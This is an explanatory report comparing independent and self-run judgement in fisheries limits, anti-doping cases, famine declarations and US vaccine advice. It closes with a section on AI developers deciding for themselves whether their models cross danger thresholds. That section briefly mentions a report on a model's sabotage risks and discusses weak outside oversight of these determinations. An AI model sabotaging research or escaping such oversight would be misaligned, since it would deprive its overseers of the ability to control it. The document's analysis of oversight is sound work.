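Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf, who work at German federal fisheries institutes of the kind Froese criticises, reply that ICES is already independent. Its advice goes through outside review, and scientists from countries with no fishing interest in the region take part. They accept that forecasts for the Baltic were too optimistic, but blame warming, pollution and a lack of oxygen, which changed faster than the models could account for. ICES has corrected for systematic errors since 2020. From 2020 until 2023, ministers set limits for western Baltic cod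 below the level ICES advised.

They also report that forecasts for 63 stocks missed the following year's estimate by 3% on average. That figure may understate how far off the forecasts were. If the average lets errors in opposite directions cancel out, one forecast that is 30% too high and another that is 24% too low also average 3%. The following year's estimate may also contain the same error as the forecast, and Edgar and colleagues found that the largest revisions for depleted stocks came only after many years.

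But the evidence favours Zimmermann and colleagues on the cause of the errors. Scientists under pressure to allow more fishing would be expected to overestimate healthy stocks as well as depleted ones. Edgar and colleagues found the opposite for healthy stocks, which suggests that the models are slow to register change in either direction. A new authority using the same surveys and models would probably repeat the mistake. But it would stop ministers from adding to the error, which would cut the excess in the invented example from 44% to 20%.

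The German scientists' democratic objection is harder to answer. Scientific evidence can't settle whether the Baltic should have more cod or more sprat, or whether a stock should recover slowly so that more fishing businesses survive. The German scientists call it undemocratic to give an unelected body the last word on such questions. In the United States, elected politicians answered the second question in advance when Congress told councils to rebuild depleted stocks as quickly as possible, generally within ten years, taking account of the needs of fishing communities. Scientists then work out how much catch that allows.

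## Did moving doping cases out of the sports federations change how they are decided?

The international federation that ran a sport's championships often also chose which athletes to test for drugs and decided what to do when a test came back positive. Champions help a federation sell tickets and broadcasts, so a case against one of them costs it money. Its president also needs the votes of national federations, whose athletes may be the ones testing positive. The heads of 16 national anti-doping agencies said that a body that both promotes and polices itself has an "inherent conflict of interest", according to Cyclingnews' *Anti-doping leaders call for complete separation from sports*.

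### From the sample to the appeal

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which the Olympic movement and governments set up in 1999, writes the code that federations and national agencies apply. The usual trigger for a case is a banned substance in the sample of an athlete who doesn't have medical permission to use it. Several parties then handle the case in turn.

| Stage | What happens | How a federation could stop or delay the case |
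|---|---|---|
| Test planning | Officials choose whom to test, where and when | Warn athletes, or leave them off the list |
| Laboratory finding | A laboratory tests the sample under a code number | Very little, unless it can get at the samples or the laboratory |
| Results management | Officials match the code to a name, check for medical permission and notify the athlete | Leave the code unmatched, or notify the athlete months later |
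| Charge | Officials decide whether to accuse the athlete | Drop the case, or pass it to a friendlier body |
| Hearing | A panel decides whether the athlete broke the rules | Choose or pressure the panel |
| Appeal | The athlete, WADA and some others can go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) | Never issue a decision, so that there is nothing to appeal |

Doping had the opposite weakness to banking, because an independent laboratory tested the samples but the federation decided the case. Laboratories also reported positive results to WADA, but only the body that had ordered the test could match the sample code to an athlete.

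Delay could also end a case permanently. Athletes have the right to have a second sample analysed, but laboratories had to keep samples for only three months. If the laboratory had discarded the second sample, the case usually failed. A case also lapsed if nobody notified the athlete within ten years.

### Weightlifting's missing cases

In January 2020 the German broadcaster ARD accused Tamás Aján, president of the International Weightlifting Federation, of corruption. The federation hired Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate. The McLaren Independent Weightlifting Investigation's *Independent Investigator Report to the Oversight and Integrity Commission* (2020) describes 40 positive results hidden in the federation's records, some of them from gold and silver medallists.

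Aján had appointed the federation's anti-doping staff and regularly demanded their confidential test plans. At least twice, they gave him a version with false dates. A single staff lawyer decided both whether an athlete had a case to answer and what the penalty should be, and Aján threatened to fire one lawyer who held that job. McLaren dismissed most of the other allegations he examined, and found that the Hungarian agency that collected many of the samples had worked properly.

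A delay in notification let Valentin Hristov, who lifted for Azerbaijan, keep competing after positive doping tests. He gave the samples in April and June 2013, and the laboratory reported the second on July 4. The federation notified him on April 11, 2014, nine months later. In the meantime he had competed at the world championships and won a gold medal in Baku. His notification letter is dated November 18, 2013, but the file's metadata show that it was created the following January.

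The federation had meanwhile handed its anti-doping work to the International Testing Agency (ITA), a new body in Lausanne. In its *Final Report* (2021), the ITA reviewed WADA's list of about 146 apparently unresolved cases from 2009 to 2019. The list included a few duplicates, so the rows below add up to slightly fewer than that.

| What the ITA found | Cases |
|---|---|
| The responsible body had already dealt with the case properly | 67 |
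| The case was a recent one that the ITA itself was handling | 23 |
| The case belonged to another anti-doping organisation | 6 |
| There was no violation | 5 |
| The ITA could still start or resume the case | 12 |
| Nobody could prosecute any more | 29 |

Bad filing probably explains some of the 29 lost cases, since the federation had no case management system and its lawyers did not hand over their files properly. In others, the federation appears to have chosen not to act. The ITA concluded that Aján had covered up 23 Azerbaijani positives in 2013. In a letter to the Azerbaijani federation that December, Aján wrote that "the knot tightens around my neck" and asked the recipients to destroy the letter. He has denied wrongdoing, according to *Weightlifting federation plagued by corruption and doping cover ups*. The anti-doping division of CAS banned him for life in 2022.

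WADA knew about the positives all along. It sent the federation at least 20 lists of pending cases from 2010 onwards and more than 350 automatic reminders. It could take a stalled case to CAS, but that was hard without the athlete's name, and until 2018 it had few real penalties for a federation that ignored WADA.

More than 600 lifters tested positive in the decade before McLaren's report, and the 29 lost cases amount to roughly 5% of the total, so even this federation processed most of its positives. The percentage understates the harm because it leaves out cases like Hristov's that ended in a ban after the medals had been awarded. National weightlifting federations had ordered the tests in 16 of the 29 lost cases, so the president in Budapest was not the only weak point.

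### Delays for sale in athletics

Officials at the world athletics federation, then called the IAAF, took money to delay doping cases. *Independence of the Doping Control Process* (2026), published by iNADO, the association of national anti-doping agencies, recounts that in 2020 a French court convicted former IAAF president Lamine Diack, his son and the federation's former anti-doping manager, among others. The court found that the scheme had involved about €3.45 million in payments and had let 23 Russian athletes keep competing. The marathon runner Liliya Shobukhova paid about €450,000, ran at the 2012 Olympics and was not banned until 2014.

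Diack admitted slowing down the Russian cases but said he did so to protect the federation's finances. Russia was about to host the 2013 world championships, and a Russian bank was a major sponsor. Even if his account is true, a federation president who took no bribe still had a financial reason to delay doping cases.

Taking the cases away from the IAAF would have solved only part of the problem. According to McLaren's earlier investigations for WADA, Russia's sports ministry was directing the Moscow laboratory to hide positive results, so those results would not have reached even an honest outsider brought in to decide the cases.

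### What replaced the federations

Athletics created its own separate body, the Athletics Integrity Unit (AIU), which began work in April 2017. It plans tests, investigates and brings charges. World Athletics, as the federation is now called, pays for the unit, but the unit has its own board. A separate tribunal now hears the cases, which an athlete's own national federation usually heard before.

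Most other sports have hired the ITA, which began operating in 2018. By November 2026 it was working for 89 international federations, according to the ITA. In 2019 CAS added a permanent anti-doping division, which rules first on cases from federations that choose to use it. Its rulings can usually be appealed to a different CAS panel.

The separation is voluntary and often partial. Some federations have given the ITA all their anti-doping work, some have given it only certain tasks, and others keep doping cases in the organisation that runs the sport. Cycling's federation made its testing body fully independent in 2013, after years of criticism over its leaders' closeness to Lance Armstrong, but did not hand results management to the ITA until 2026. The 2027 version of the code only "encourages" federations to keep anti-doping work apart from the running of the sport, as far as their resources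 allow.

### Are cases faster and more frequent now?

The number of weightlifting cases hardly changed. The 600 positives in the decade McLaren examined average about 60 a year. The ITA processed 121 potential violations in its first two years, also about 60 a year, although the pandemic reduced testing in that period. Positives do seem to have led to decisions more reliably after the move. The ITA reported no unreasonable delays in the 23 recent cases on WADA's list, but it was assessing its own work in a report that also praised the federation for hiring it.

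The new Athletics Integrity Unit has pursued famous athletes. It reported 120 proceedings since April 2017 in an early release, *Athletics Integrity Unit unveils transparency measures releases details of 109 disciplinary cases*, and published 109 of them, involving 103 elite athletes, on its website. In 2020 it won a two-year ban against Christian Coleman, the world 100-metre champion, for missed tests, which CAS later cut to 18 months. Ruth Chepngetich, who held the women's marathon record, gave a positive sample in March 2025 and received a three-year ban that October.

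Seven months is much quicker than Shobukhova's case, but the comparison is unfair because bribery delayed her case, while the athlete in the quicker one admitted the violation. The old system also banned stars. Nobody appears to have published typical times from laboratory report to decision for the same sport before and after the change.

Counts of positive tests can't show whether the move changed how cases are decided. Suppose that 100 of a sport's 1,000 athletes are doping. Tests catch 10 of them, and the federation covers up three cases and bans the other seven athletes. A new body then takes over and tests more effectively, which deters half of the dopers. It catches 10 of the remaining 50 and bans all 10. Doping has halved and the new body covers up no cases, but the number of positives is still 10. Counts also depend on how much a body tests. Before the 2024 Olympics, the AIU raised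 the average number of tests per athlete to 5.4, from 4.2 before the previous year's world championships.

No controlled comparison exists either, and the sports that changed first were mostly those with the worst scandals. WADA also tightened its rules in the same years. It made its central database compulsory in 2015, required officials from 2016 to enter the forms that link samples to athletes, and gained stronger penalties for organisations that broke its rules in 2018. Those changes alone would have made it harder to hide a positive test.

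Because federations joined the ITA at different times, researchers could compare how long cases took in sports that had just joined and in sports that had not yet joined. WADA's database should hold many of the dates they would need.

### Who controls the new bodies?

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) founded the ITA, and critics questioned its independence from the start. The Sports Integrity Initiative (2018) noted that the first board included an IOC member, the president of the association of summer Olympic federations, and Kirsty Coventry as the athletes' representative. Coventry has been IOC president since 2025. Even the board's "independent" members need approval from the IOC, the federations and the athletes before WADA vets and ratifies them, according to minutes published by the ITA (2026).

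The Olympic movement's share of the ITA's budget has fallen to 9%, according to an IOC statement reproduced by ADAS, Serbia's anti-doping agency. Most of the rest comes from the sports bodies that hire the ITA. It therefore now depends less on one powerful funder and more on its clients, as an auditor does. A federation can also choose which tasks to outsource, as iNADO complained in *The benefit of expanding operational independence for doping control activities* (2025).

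In weightlifting, this dependence did not stop the ITA from charging Aján and a serving vice-president of the federation that was its client. But the federation's new leaders wanted to break with Aján, and the sport's place at the Olympics was at risk. A harder test would be a case against a popular champion in a rich sport whose leaders wanted it dropped.

WADA, which supervises all these bodies, also has a conflict of interest. In 2019 the IOC provided half of its $34.6 million budget, and the Olympic movement held six of the 12 seats on its executive board, according to Inquirer Sports' *IOC's large role in anti-doping creates conflict of interest* (2019). Governments provided the other half, and some of them badly want medals. Dick Pound, WADA's first president, defended having insiders on the board, saying that the work needs expertise and that independence is "a frame of mind". WADA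 has since enlarged its boards and adopted reforms meant to make them more independent, but sport and governments still share the funding.

### The Chinese swimmers

The best-known recent dispute concerns a national agency. In January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug, at a domestic competition. China's anti-doping agency concluded that they had eaten contaminated food from a hotel kitchen. It found no violation, suspended nobody and published nothing. WADA and the world swimming federation could have appealed to CAS, but neither did. Several of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer, and the public learned of the case only in April 2024.

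WADA said the amounts were tiny, the swimmers had stayed in the same hotel, and it had no evidence to disprove contamination. Critics replied that nobody had explained how a heart drug got into the kitchen, and that the rules normally required provisional suspensions and public disclosure even if the swimmers were blameless. Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor whom WADA asked to review its conduct, found the decision not to appeal reasonable and saw no favouritism, but he criticised the Chinese agency's procedure.

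The swimmers may well have been innocent, but a Chinese agency had cleared Chinese athletes in private, and an appeal would have put the evidence before outside arbitrators. WADA's power to appeal was the main safeguard against national bias. That power could reassure other athletes only if they knew WADA had considered using it.

### Who should test at the Olympics?

WADA responded to the swimmers' case by setting up a working group on the independence of national agencies (WADA's *Working Group on the Cottier Report Implementation* (2024)). In June 2026 the group recommended that a host country's agency should not plan tests, select athletes or manage results at major events. Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026) quotes WADA's president, Witold Bańka, as saying that this would protect events from allegations of bias, "whether justified or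 not".

The United States, which will host the 2028 Olympics, objected. According to Sport Resolutions (2026), Sara Carter, the White House drug policy director, argued that the sports federations and the private organisations they hire have even stronger conflicts of interest than national agencies do. She also expected higher costs without better testing. The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) called the plan "a dangerous step backwards" that would return control to sport.

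Each side has identified a real weakness in the other's preferred tester. A host agency might go easy on home athletes, and a body working for the organisers might want to avoid a scandal at the event. Both sides also have an interest in the work. USADA is attacking WADA over the swimmers, and iNADO notes that national agencies increasingly earn money by selling their services to event organisers.

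WADA's executive committee unanimously approved a narrower version on September 10, 2026. From January 2027, host agencies may not help plan tests or select athletes at the Olympics and Paralympics. Their staff may not test home athletes either, unless other arrangements are impractical. The United States had no vote because it had lost its seat after failing to pay its 2024 contribution, according to *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026).

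The new rule may change less than the dispute over it suggests. WADA's vice-president, Yang Yang, said in June that the Olympics already used an independent process. At other major events, where the change would have mattered more, international federations will apply the rule only when they consider it appropriate. Host agencies can still contribute intelligence, investigations and local knowledge, which makes it harder for an outside planner to overlook a suspicious home athlete. In late November the ITA was still discussing the arrangements for Los Angeles with USADA, WADA and the organisers.

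## What goes wrong when an independent body decides?

An independent body may depend on the party it is judging for information or access. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) could do little about stalled doping cases in weightlifting because the sport's federation held the athletes' names. This dependence is deadliest in a famine, where a government that disputes that people are starving may also decide which researchers can reach them.

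### Kept away from the evidence

UN agencies, charities and governments run the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-step scale of hunger. An area must meet all three thresholds in IPC (2025) to reach the top step, famine. The last column of the table applies these thresholds to an imaginary district of 100,000 people, with 20,000 households and 16,000 children under five.

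| Condition | Threshold | In the district |
|---|---|---|
| Households with an extreme lack of food | 20% | 4,000 households |
| Young children with acute malnutrition | 30% | 4,800 children |
| Deaths from hunger, or from hunger and disease together | 2 per 10,000 people a day | 20 deaths a day |

The last threshold guarantees that a famine finding comes late. If analysts need three months to confirm the death rate, about 1,800 people in the district die in the meantime. The threshold is also harder to reach where few people normally die. Before the war, about 3 in 1,000 people died each year in Gaza, so the death rate there would have to rise about 24-fold to reach it, compared with eightfold in a place where 9 in 1,000 normally die.

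A working group in each country, usually under government leadership, analyses the data first. The Famine Review Committee, a small panel of outside experts, then checks any suspected famine. FEWS NET (2024), an early-warning service that the US government funds, says that it and similar organisations do not declare a famine without this review. NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* points out that the committee's findings carry legal weight because starving civilians can be a war crime. A government at war therefore has reason to fear legal consequences as well as embarrassment.

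In June 2021, during the war in Tigray, an IPC analysis estimated that 353,000 people in and around the region faced catastrophic hunger. Ethiopia's government did not endorse the analysis, and the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, told the BBC that there was no hunger in Tigray. The review committee saw a serious risk of famine but had too little data to classify one. The government then stopped taking part in IPC analyses, and the war ended in November 2022 without a determination. A huge famine may have gone undeclared, but nobody has the data to prove it.

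Outsiders had better evidence in Sudan. In February 2024 the charity Doctors Without Borders reported 2.5 deaths per 10,000 people a day in Zamzam, a large camp in Darfur. By late April it had screened more than 46,000 children there and found 30% of them acutely malnourished. Those children were not a random sample, so the screening could not establish that there was a famine. The IPC's Famine Review Committee found famine in Zamzam on August 1, more than three months after the screening. Sudan's military-led government rejected the finding. In December it suspended participation in the IPC, a day before a new analysis found famine in five areas.

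When the committee found famine in and around Gaza City in August 2025, Israel accused the IPC of lowering its standards and using biased data. The committee had relied on measurements of children's upper arms, for which the threshold is 15% of children acutely malnourished, because nobody could weigh and measure a proper sample. It had also inferred that deaths had crossed the threshold, since records missed many of them. The IPC replied that its rules had long allowed the arm measurement. Israel was right that the evidence on deaths was incomplete, but this was in large part because of the war and Israel's own restrictions on access.

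The IPC has adapted its rules to missing data. Its 2019 manual added fuller procedures for famine and for areas that aid workers struggle to reach. A partner organisation that suspects a famine can ask for a review. The "Famine Likely" label, described in an IPC fact sheet, let analysts warn of a famine they could not fully document. These measures make government obstruction less effective, but relying on weaker evidence brings more false alarms and makes findings easier to dispute.

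In December 2025, two months into a ceasefire, the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine. Conditions in Sudan have worsened. Surveys since January 2026 found critical malnutrition across much of Darfur, according to *SUDAN* (IPC, 2026). *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* (IRC) reports that child malnutrition in two South Darfur camps has passed the famine threshold, which is not enough by itself for a famine classification. In late November, *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026) listed Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, northern Nigeria and Yemen as the places in gravest danger. The risk has receded in the Somali city of Baidoa, according to *SOMALIA* (IPC, 2026).

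Lack of access to evidence is mainly a problem for independent bodies. A party that judges itself usually has access to its own evidence, though it may avoid collecting any.

### Replacing the judges

The bound party, or a politician who sympathises with it, can also change who sits on the body without altering its powers. The clearest recent case is the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts that recommends which vaccines Americans should receive. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) decides whether to adopt its advice.

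The committee's votes also affect who pays for vaccines. Almost every insurer must cover recommended vaccines free of charge, according to *ACIP, CDC, and Insurance Coverage of Vaccines in the United States*, by the health policy organisation KFF. The programme that supplies free vaccines to nearly half of American children must cover them too, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New ACIP Charter Signals Possible Change in Priorities for Committee* (2026).

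On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. He announced the first replacements two days later, although selecting a member had usually taken about two years. Members served overlapping terms, and Kennedy's department said that without the dismissals the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. The overlapping terms slowed political control of the committee, but they could not prevent it when the secretary had the power to dismiss every member at once.

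Kennedy said the old vaccine committee was a "rubber stamp" for industry, according to California Insider's *Judge Blocks Appointees to RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel*. That complaint would have been stronger in 2000. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in 2025 that the share of members declaring a conflict of interest fell from 43% that year to 5% in 2024.

KFF's *Recent Changes in Federal Vaccine Recommendations* traces what the new members' main decisions meant for insurance.

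| Meeting | Decision | Effect on free coverage |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Add a new antibody that protects infants from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) | Extended to the antibody |
| June 2025 | Stop using flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal | Ended for those vaccines |
| September 2025 | Leave COVID-19 vaccination to individual decisions | Unchanged |
| September 2025 | Give the chickenpox vaccine separately, not combined with measles, mumps and rubella | Ended for the combined vaccine |
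| December 2025 | Leave hepatitis B vaccination to individual decisions if the mother tests negative | Unchanged |

These votes took away little coverage, because families could still get free alternatives to the two vaccines that lost it. The larger change was in the advice. Doctors give a routine vaccine unless there is a reason not to, but a vaccine labeled an "individual decision" requires a conversation first. Commonwealth Fund's *New Federal Vaccine Recommendations Introduce Ambiguity* reports that some private plans have also failed to fully cover vaccines in that category.

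In January 2026 the CDC's acting director cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without consulting even the new committee. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* describes how federal officials wrote the schedule themselves, citing other countries' practice, public trust and vaccine safety. One likely reason Kennedy replaced the committee's members, even though officials could bypass it, is that federal insurance law refers to the committee's own recommendations, so whoever controls its votes has a power that an override would not provide. The new members also inherited the authority that their predecessors had built up over 60 years.

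Medical groups sued, and on March 16, 2026, a federal judge suspended the January schedule, 13 appointments and the new members' votes (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). Federal law requires such committees to be "fairly balanced". Of the 13 members whose qualifications he examined, the judge found no evidence of vaccine expertise for six and too little for another three, though he accepted that many were experts in other fields. The ruling is preliminary, and its record is thin because the government offered little beyond the short biographies on the committee's website.

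The government has appealed only the block on the appointments. Its lawyers complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that a single judge had frozen the national immunization system. At the hearing on October 6, the appeals court's chief judge said that Murphy had not explained why blocking the appointees was justified (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). By then, the committee had not met since the ruling.

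The court could suspend the new members' decisions, but it did not bring the old members back. It also suspended a vote that few doctors opposed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026), nobody is sure whether the recommendation for the new RSV antibody still stands. Medical societies have published their own schedules, which some states have adopted. Health insurers promised to keep covering everything on the September 1, 2025 list, but only until the end of 2026.

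Kennedy may get another chance. A revised charter broadens the expertise members may have and focuses more on vaccine safety. CIDRAP's *State of U.S. Vaccine Policy* (2026) reports that the charter leaves him the final say over membership and does not specify how often the committee must meet. In May, President Trump ordered the CDC and the committee to review the January schedule and update the official one.

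Rules on balance and expertise helped here because the court could enforce them, but it did so only nine months after the dismissals. Protection against dismissal would have worked sooner, though politicians may get around it through later appointments, as they seem to have done at central banks. Only independent determination can fail this way, because a company that judges itself has no outside judge to replace. The failure is also hard for the public to notice, since the body keeps its name and legal powers.

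### Findings that nobody has to act on

A famine finding does not oblige any government to send food or stop fighting. Fighters overran Zamzam in April 2025, eight months after the committee found famine there, and hundreds of thousands of people fled. Governments can ignore a famine without formally deciding to, whereas fisheries ministers have to vote to set catch limits above scientific advice.

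A finding can still do good if aid workers can get in. In February 2017 the UN and South Sudan's government declared famine in two counties. Agencies rushed in food, and the famine was over by June. In 2022 the review committee projected famine around Baidoa unless aid increased. Aid increased, and the area stayed just below the famine thresholds. The forecast probably saved lives, though it looks like a false alarm, as an auditor's warning does when the company survives. Neither case shows how much the finding itself achieved, because donors were already paying attention.

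One remedy is to require the government to respond to the independent body's advice. In Britain, an independent committee recommends a limit on the country's greenhouse gas emissions for each of a series of periods, and a government that sets a different limit must publish its reasons. Governments accepted the recommended limit for each of the first six periods. But in 2025 the committee judged that credible plans covered 38% of the cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 target. The duty to explain made ministers accept the limits but did much less to make them carry out the policies needed to meet them.

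Companies that judge themselves also ignore warnings, as General Motors did with its own engineers' reports. But once a carmaker formally declares a defect, the law requires it to repair the defect, and the people who declared it can usually order the repair. An independent adviser has to persuade someone else to act, and that person may have opposed the finding from the start.

### The democratic objection

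Resistance to an independent body is sometimes justified, because a technical decision can move money from one group to another. If interest rates rise by four percentage points, a household with a £200,000 variable-rate mortgage pays about £8,000 more a year, while someone with £200,000 in savings may earn that much more. Voters who object can remove a finance minister but not a central banker. Experts may also fail to notice harm to people they never meet.

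Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, took this objection seriously in *Unelected Power* (2018). He argued that legislators should delegate a task only if they can set a clear objective, and should make the big choices about who gains and who loses themselves. A narrow mandate works well for counting deaths against a famine threshold but less well for setting interest rates, because every rate decision has distributive effects, however precisely the law states the inflation target.

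Publishing an independent body's reasons can show the public the wider effects of its decisions. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court objected that the European Central Bank had not shown how it weighed the effects of its bond purchases on savers, pensions and house prices. The bank released more documents, and in July the German parliament said it was satisfied. Citizens received an explanation of the purchases but still had no vote on them.

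An open override goes further because it returns the decision to elected politicians. After the government fought publicly with the central bank's governor in 1961, Canada adopted a law in 1967 that lets the finance minister give the bank a written order, which the minister must publish. No minister has issued one. Ministers may have agreed with the bank or feared the publicity, but they may also have influenced it in private.

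Kennedy could have used a similar route. An elected administration is entitled to change vaccine policy, and the usual procedure allowed the CDC to hear the old committee's advice and reject it. Voters would then have known that the government was departing from expert opinion. Replacing the experts made the change look like expert advice, which makes it harder for voters to hold the administration responsible.

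The objection is strongest when power moves from an elected government to experts, and much weaker when it moves from a company such as General Motors, whose managers were not elected either.

### When the bound party stops looking

An independent body is supposed to add a second check, but the bound party may respond by stopping its own. Suppose a company working alone would notice 60% of its dangerous faults and an outside inspector would notice 70%. Suppose also, as in the table, that each is equally likely to miss a fault whether or not the other notices it.

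| Arrangement | Company notices | Inspector notices | At least one notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | 60% | None | 60% |
| Both look hard | 60% | 70% | 88% |
| Company relaxes | 20% | 70% | 76% |
| Company stops looking | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Company stops and the inspector is poor | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Hiring the inspector raises the chance that the faults come to light by 28 percentage points if the company keeps looking, but by only ten if it stops. If the inspector is poor and the company stops looking, the faults are less likely to come to light than before the inspector was hired.

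Some food companies have relied on outside audits of their suppliers, while others have done their own inspections. Salmonella in products from the Peanut Corporation of America sickened more than 700 people in 2008 and 2009 and may have contributed to nine deaths. An outside auditor had rated its Georgia plant "superior". Kellogg relied on audits of this kind and bought peanut paste from the company. Nestlé sent its own inspectors to two of the company's plants, in 2002 and 2006, and refused to buy from either. The Peanut Corporation paid for its own audit, so the case is weak evidence of how well a truly independent inspector would have done. But Kellogg could have made the same mistake with any inspector it trusted.

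American food safety rules now require many manufacturers to verify that their suppliers control serious hazards. This leaves the manufacturers with some of the responsibility, although they may still use an outside audit as evidence.

Governments can also use the lack of a finding from an independent body as an excuse not to act. Analysts had warned about hunger in Somalia since late 2010, but large sums arrived only after the UN declared famine in July 2011. About 258,000 people died in that famine, roughly half of them before the declaration. Donors could have acted on the earlier warnings, but the lack of a declaration gave them an excuse to wait. A body can weaken this excuse by also publishing alerts for less severe conditions and by stating clearly when it has made no finding because it lacks data. A party that judges itself cannot use this excuse, because it is responsible for making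 the finding.

### Money and people

Whoever funds an independent body can cut off its budget, and this is a greater danger than the expense of running it. FEWS NET, the US-funded famine warning system, went offline for months after the Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025. The expense is usually small compared with what is at stake. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, for example, costs around £5 million a year and checks plans to spend more than £1 trillion.

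A funder may not even need to threaten anyone. In December 2024, FEWS NET, which the US government funded, warned of famine in northern Gaza. The US ambassador to Israel, Jacob Lew, publicly called the report irresponsible because it used an outdated population figure, and FEWS NET withdrew it within days. His criticism of the figure had merit, since tens of thousands of people had left the area. But an outside observer could not tell whether FEWS NET was correcting a mistake or giving in to its funder. Having several funders would weaken that suspicion, though each would still expect something for its money.

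Experts are harder to replace than money. Few people have worked on enough famines to judge disputed data from a war zone, and many vaccine researchers have worked with a manufacturer. The vaccine committee let members with a declared conflict join discussions but not vote on the products concerned. This keeps more expertise than banning everyone with a past connection, but the public has to trust members to declare their ties.

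A company that judges itself lacks disinterested experts, because its engineers all depend on it for their pay. Outside experts can have interests too, though less obvious ones. Two of the people Kennedy first appointed to replace the supposedly conflicted members of the federal vaccine advisory committee, Robert Malone and Martin Kulldorff, had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck.

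## Who decides whether an AI developer has crossed its own danger threshold?

Disinterested experts are especially scarce in artificial intelligence, because the companies that build the most capable models employ many of the people who know how to test them. Those companies also write their own triggers, called capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which a model could cause severe harm unless its developer adds safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds, and what they will do when a model reaches one, in policies called safety frameworks.

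METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
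|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Its own experts, usually with some outside feedback | Its own staff, with a review by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Its own staff, with outsiders "where required or appropriate" |
| Who determines | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership | An internal governance body |
| Who can override | The board and a trust must approve some decisions; no outsider can | The board; no outsider can | No outsider |
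| What the public sees | A risk report every three to six months, with redactions marked | Test results and safeguards for major models | Test results for major models |

All three companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. The executives need their approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of that framework, calls the framework's new governance section thin and its accountability to outsiders limited.

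### Biological weapons and precaution

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

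In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the lower threshold, though it had not determined that the model had done so. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold in that model's September 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests and safeguards). In November Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

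In July 2025, OpenAI also treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that by December the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk.

Acting on suspicion reduces delay, and it is practical for developers because the consequence is mild. A company that declares the lower threshold crossed must filter dangerous requests and guard the model against theft, but it can still sell the model. The State Department likewise seemed more willing to declare coups after a waiver made such declarations less restrictive.

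Crossing the higher threshold would require little more of Anthropic. It plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. The policy includes much tougher security only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic therefore had little to gain from denying that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold, which makes its finding more believable. But declaring the threshold crossed would also have added little protection.

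### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

The threshold for automated research has been harder to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but acknowledged that ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, much like the one that crossing the threshold would have required. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

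Under the July 2026 policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to bring still faster progress. In Anthropic's example, if "effective" computing power normally improves ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement in a year.

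In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version added that the overall speed-up could plausibly be greater than a factor of two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean about a 76-fold improvement, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two, a difference far too small to measure reliably. The public statement may have been Anthropic's honest best estimate, but it left out how close the judgment was.

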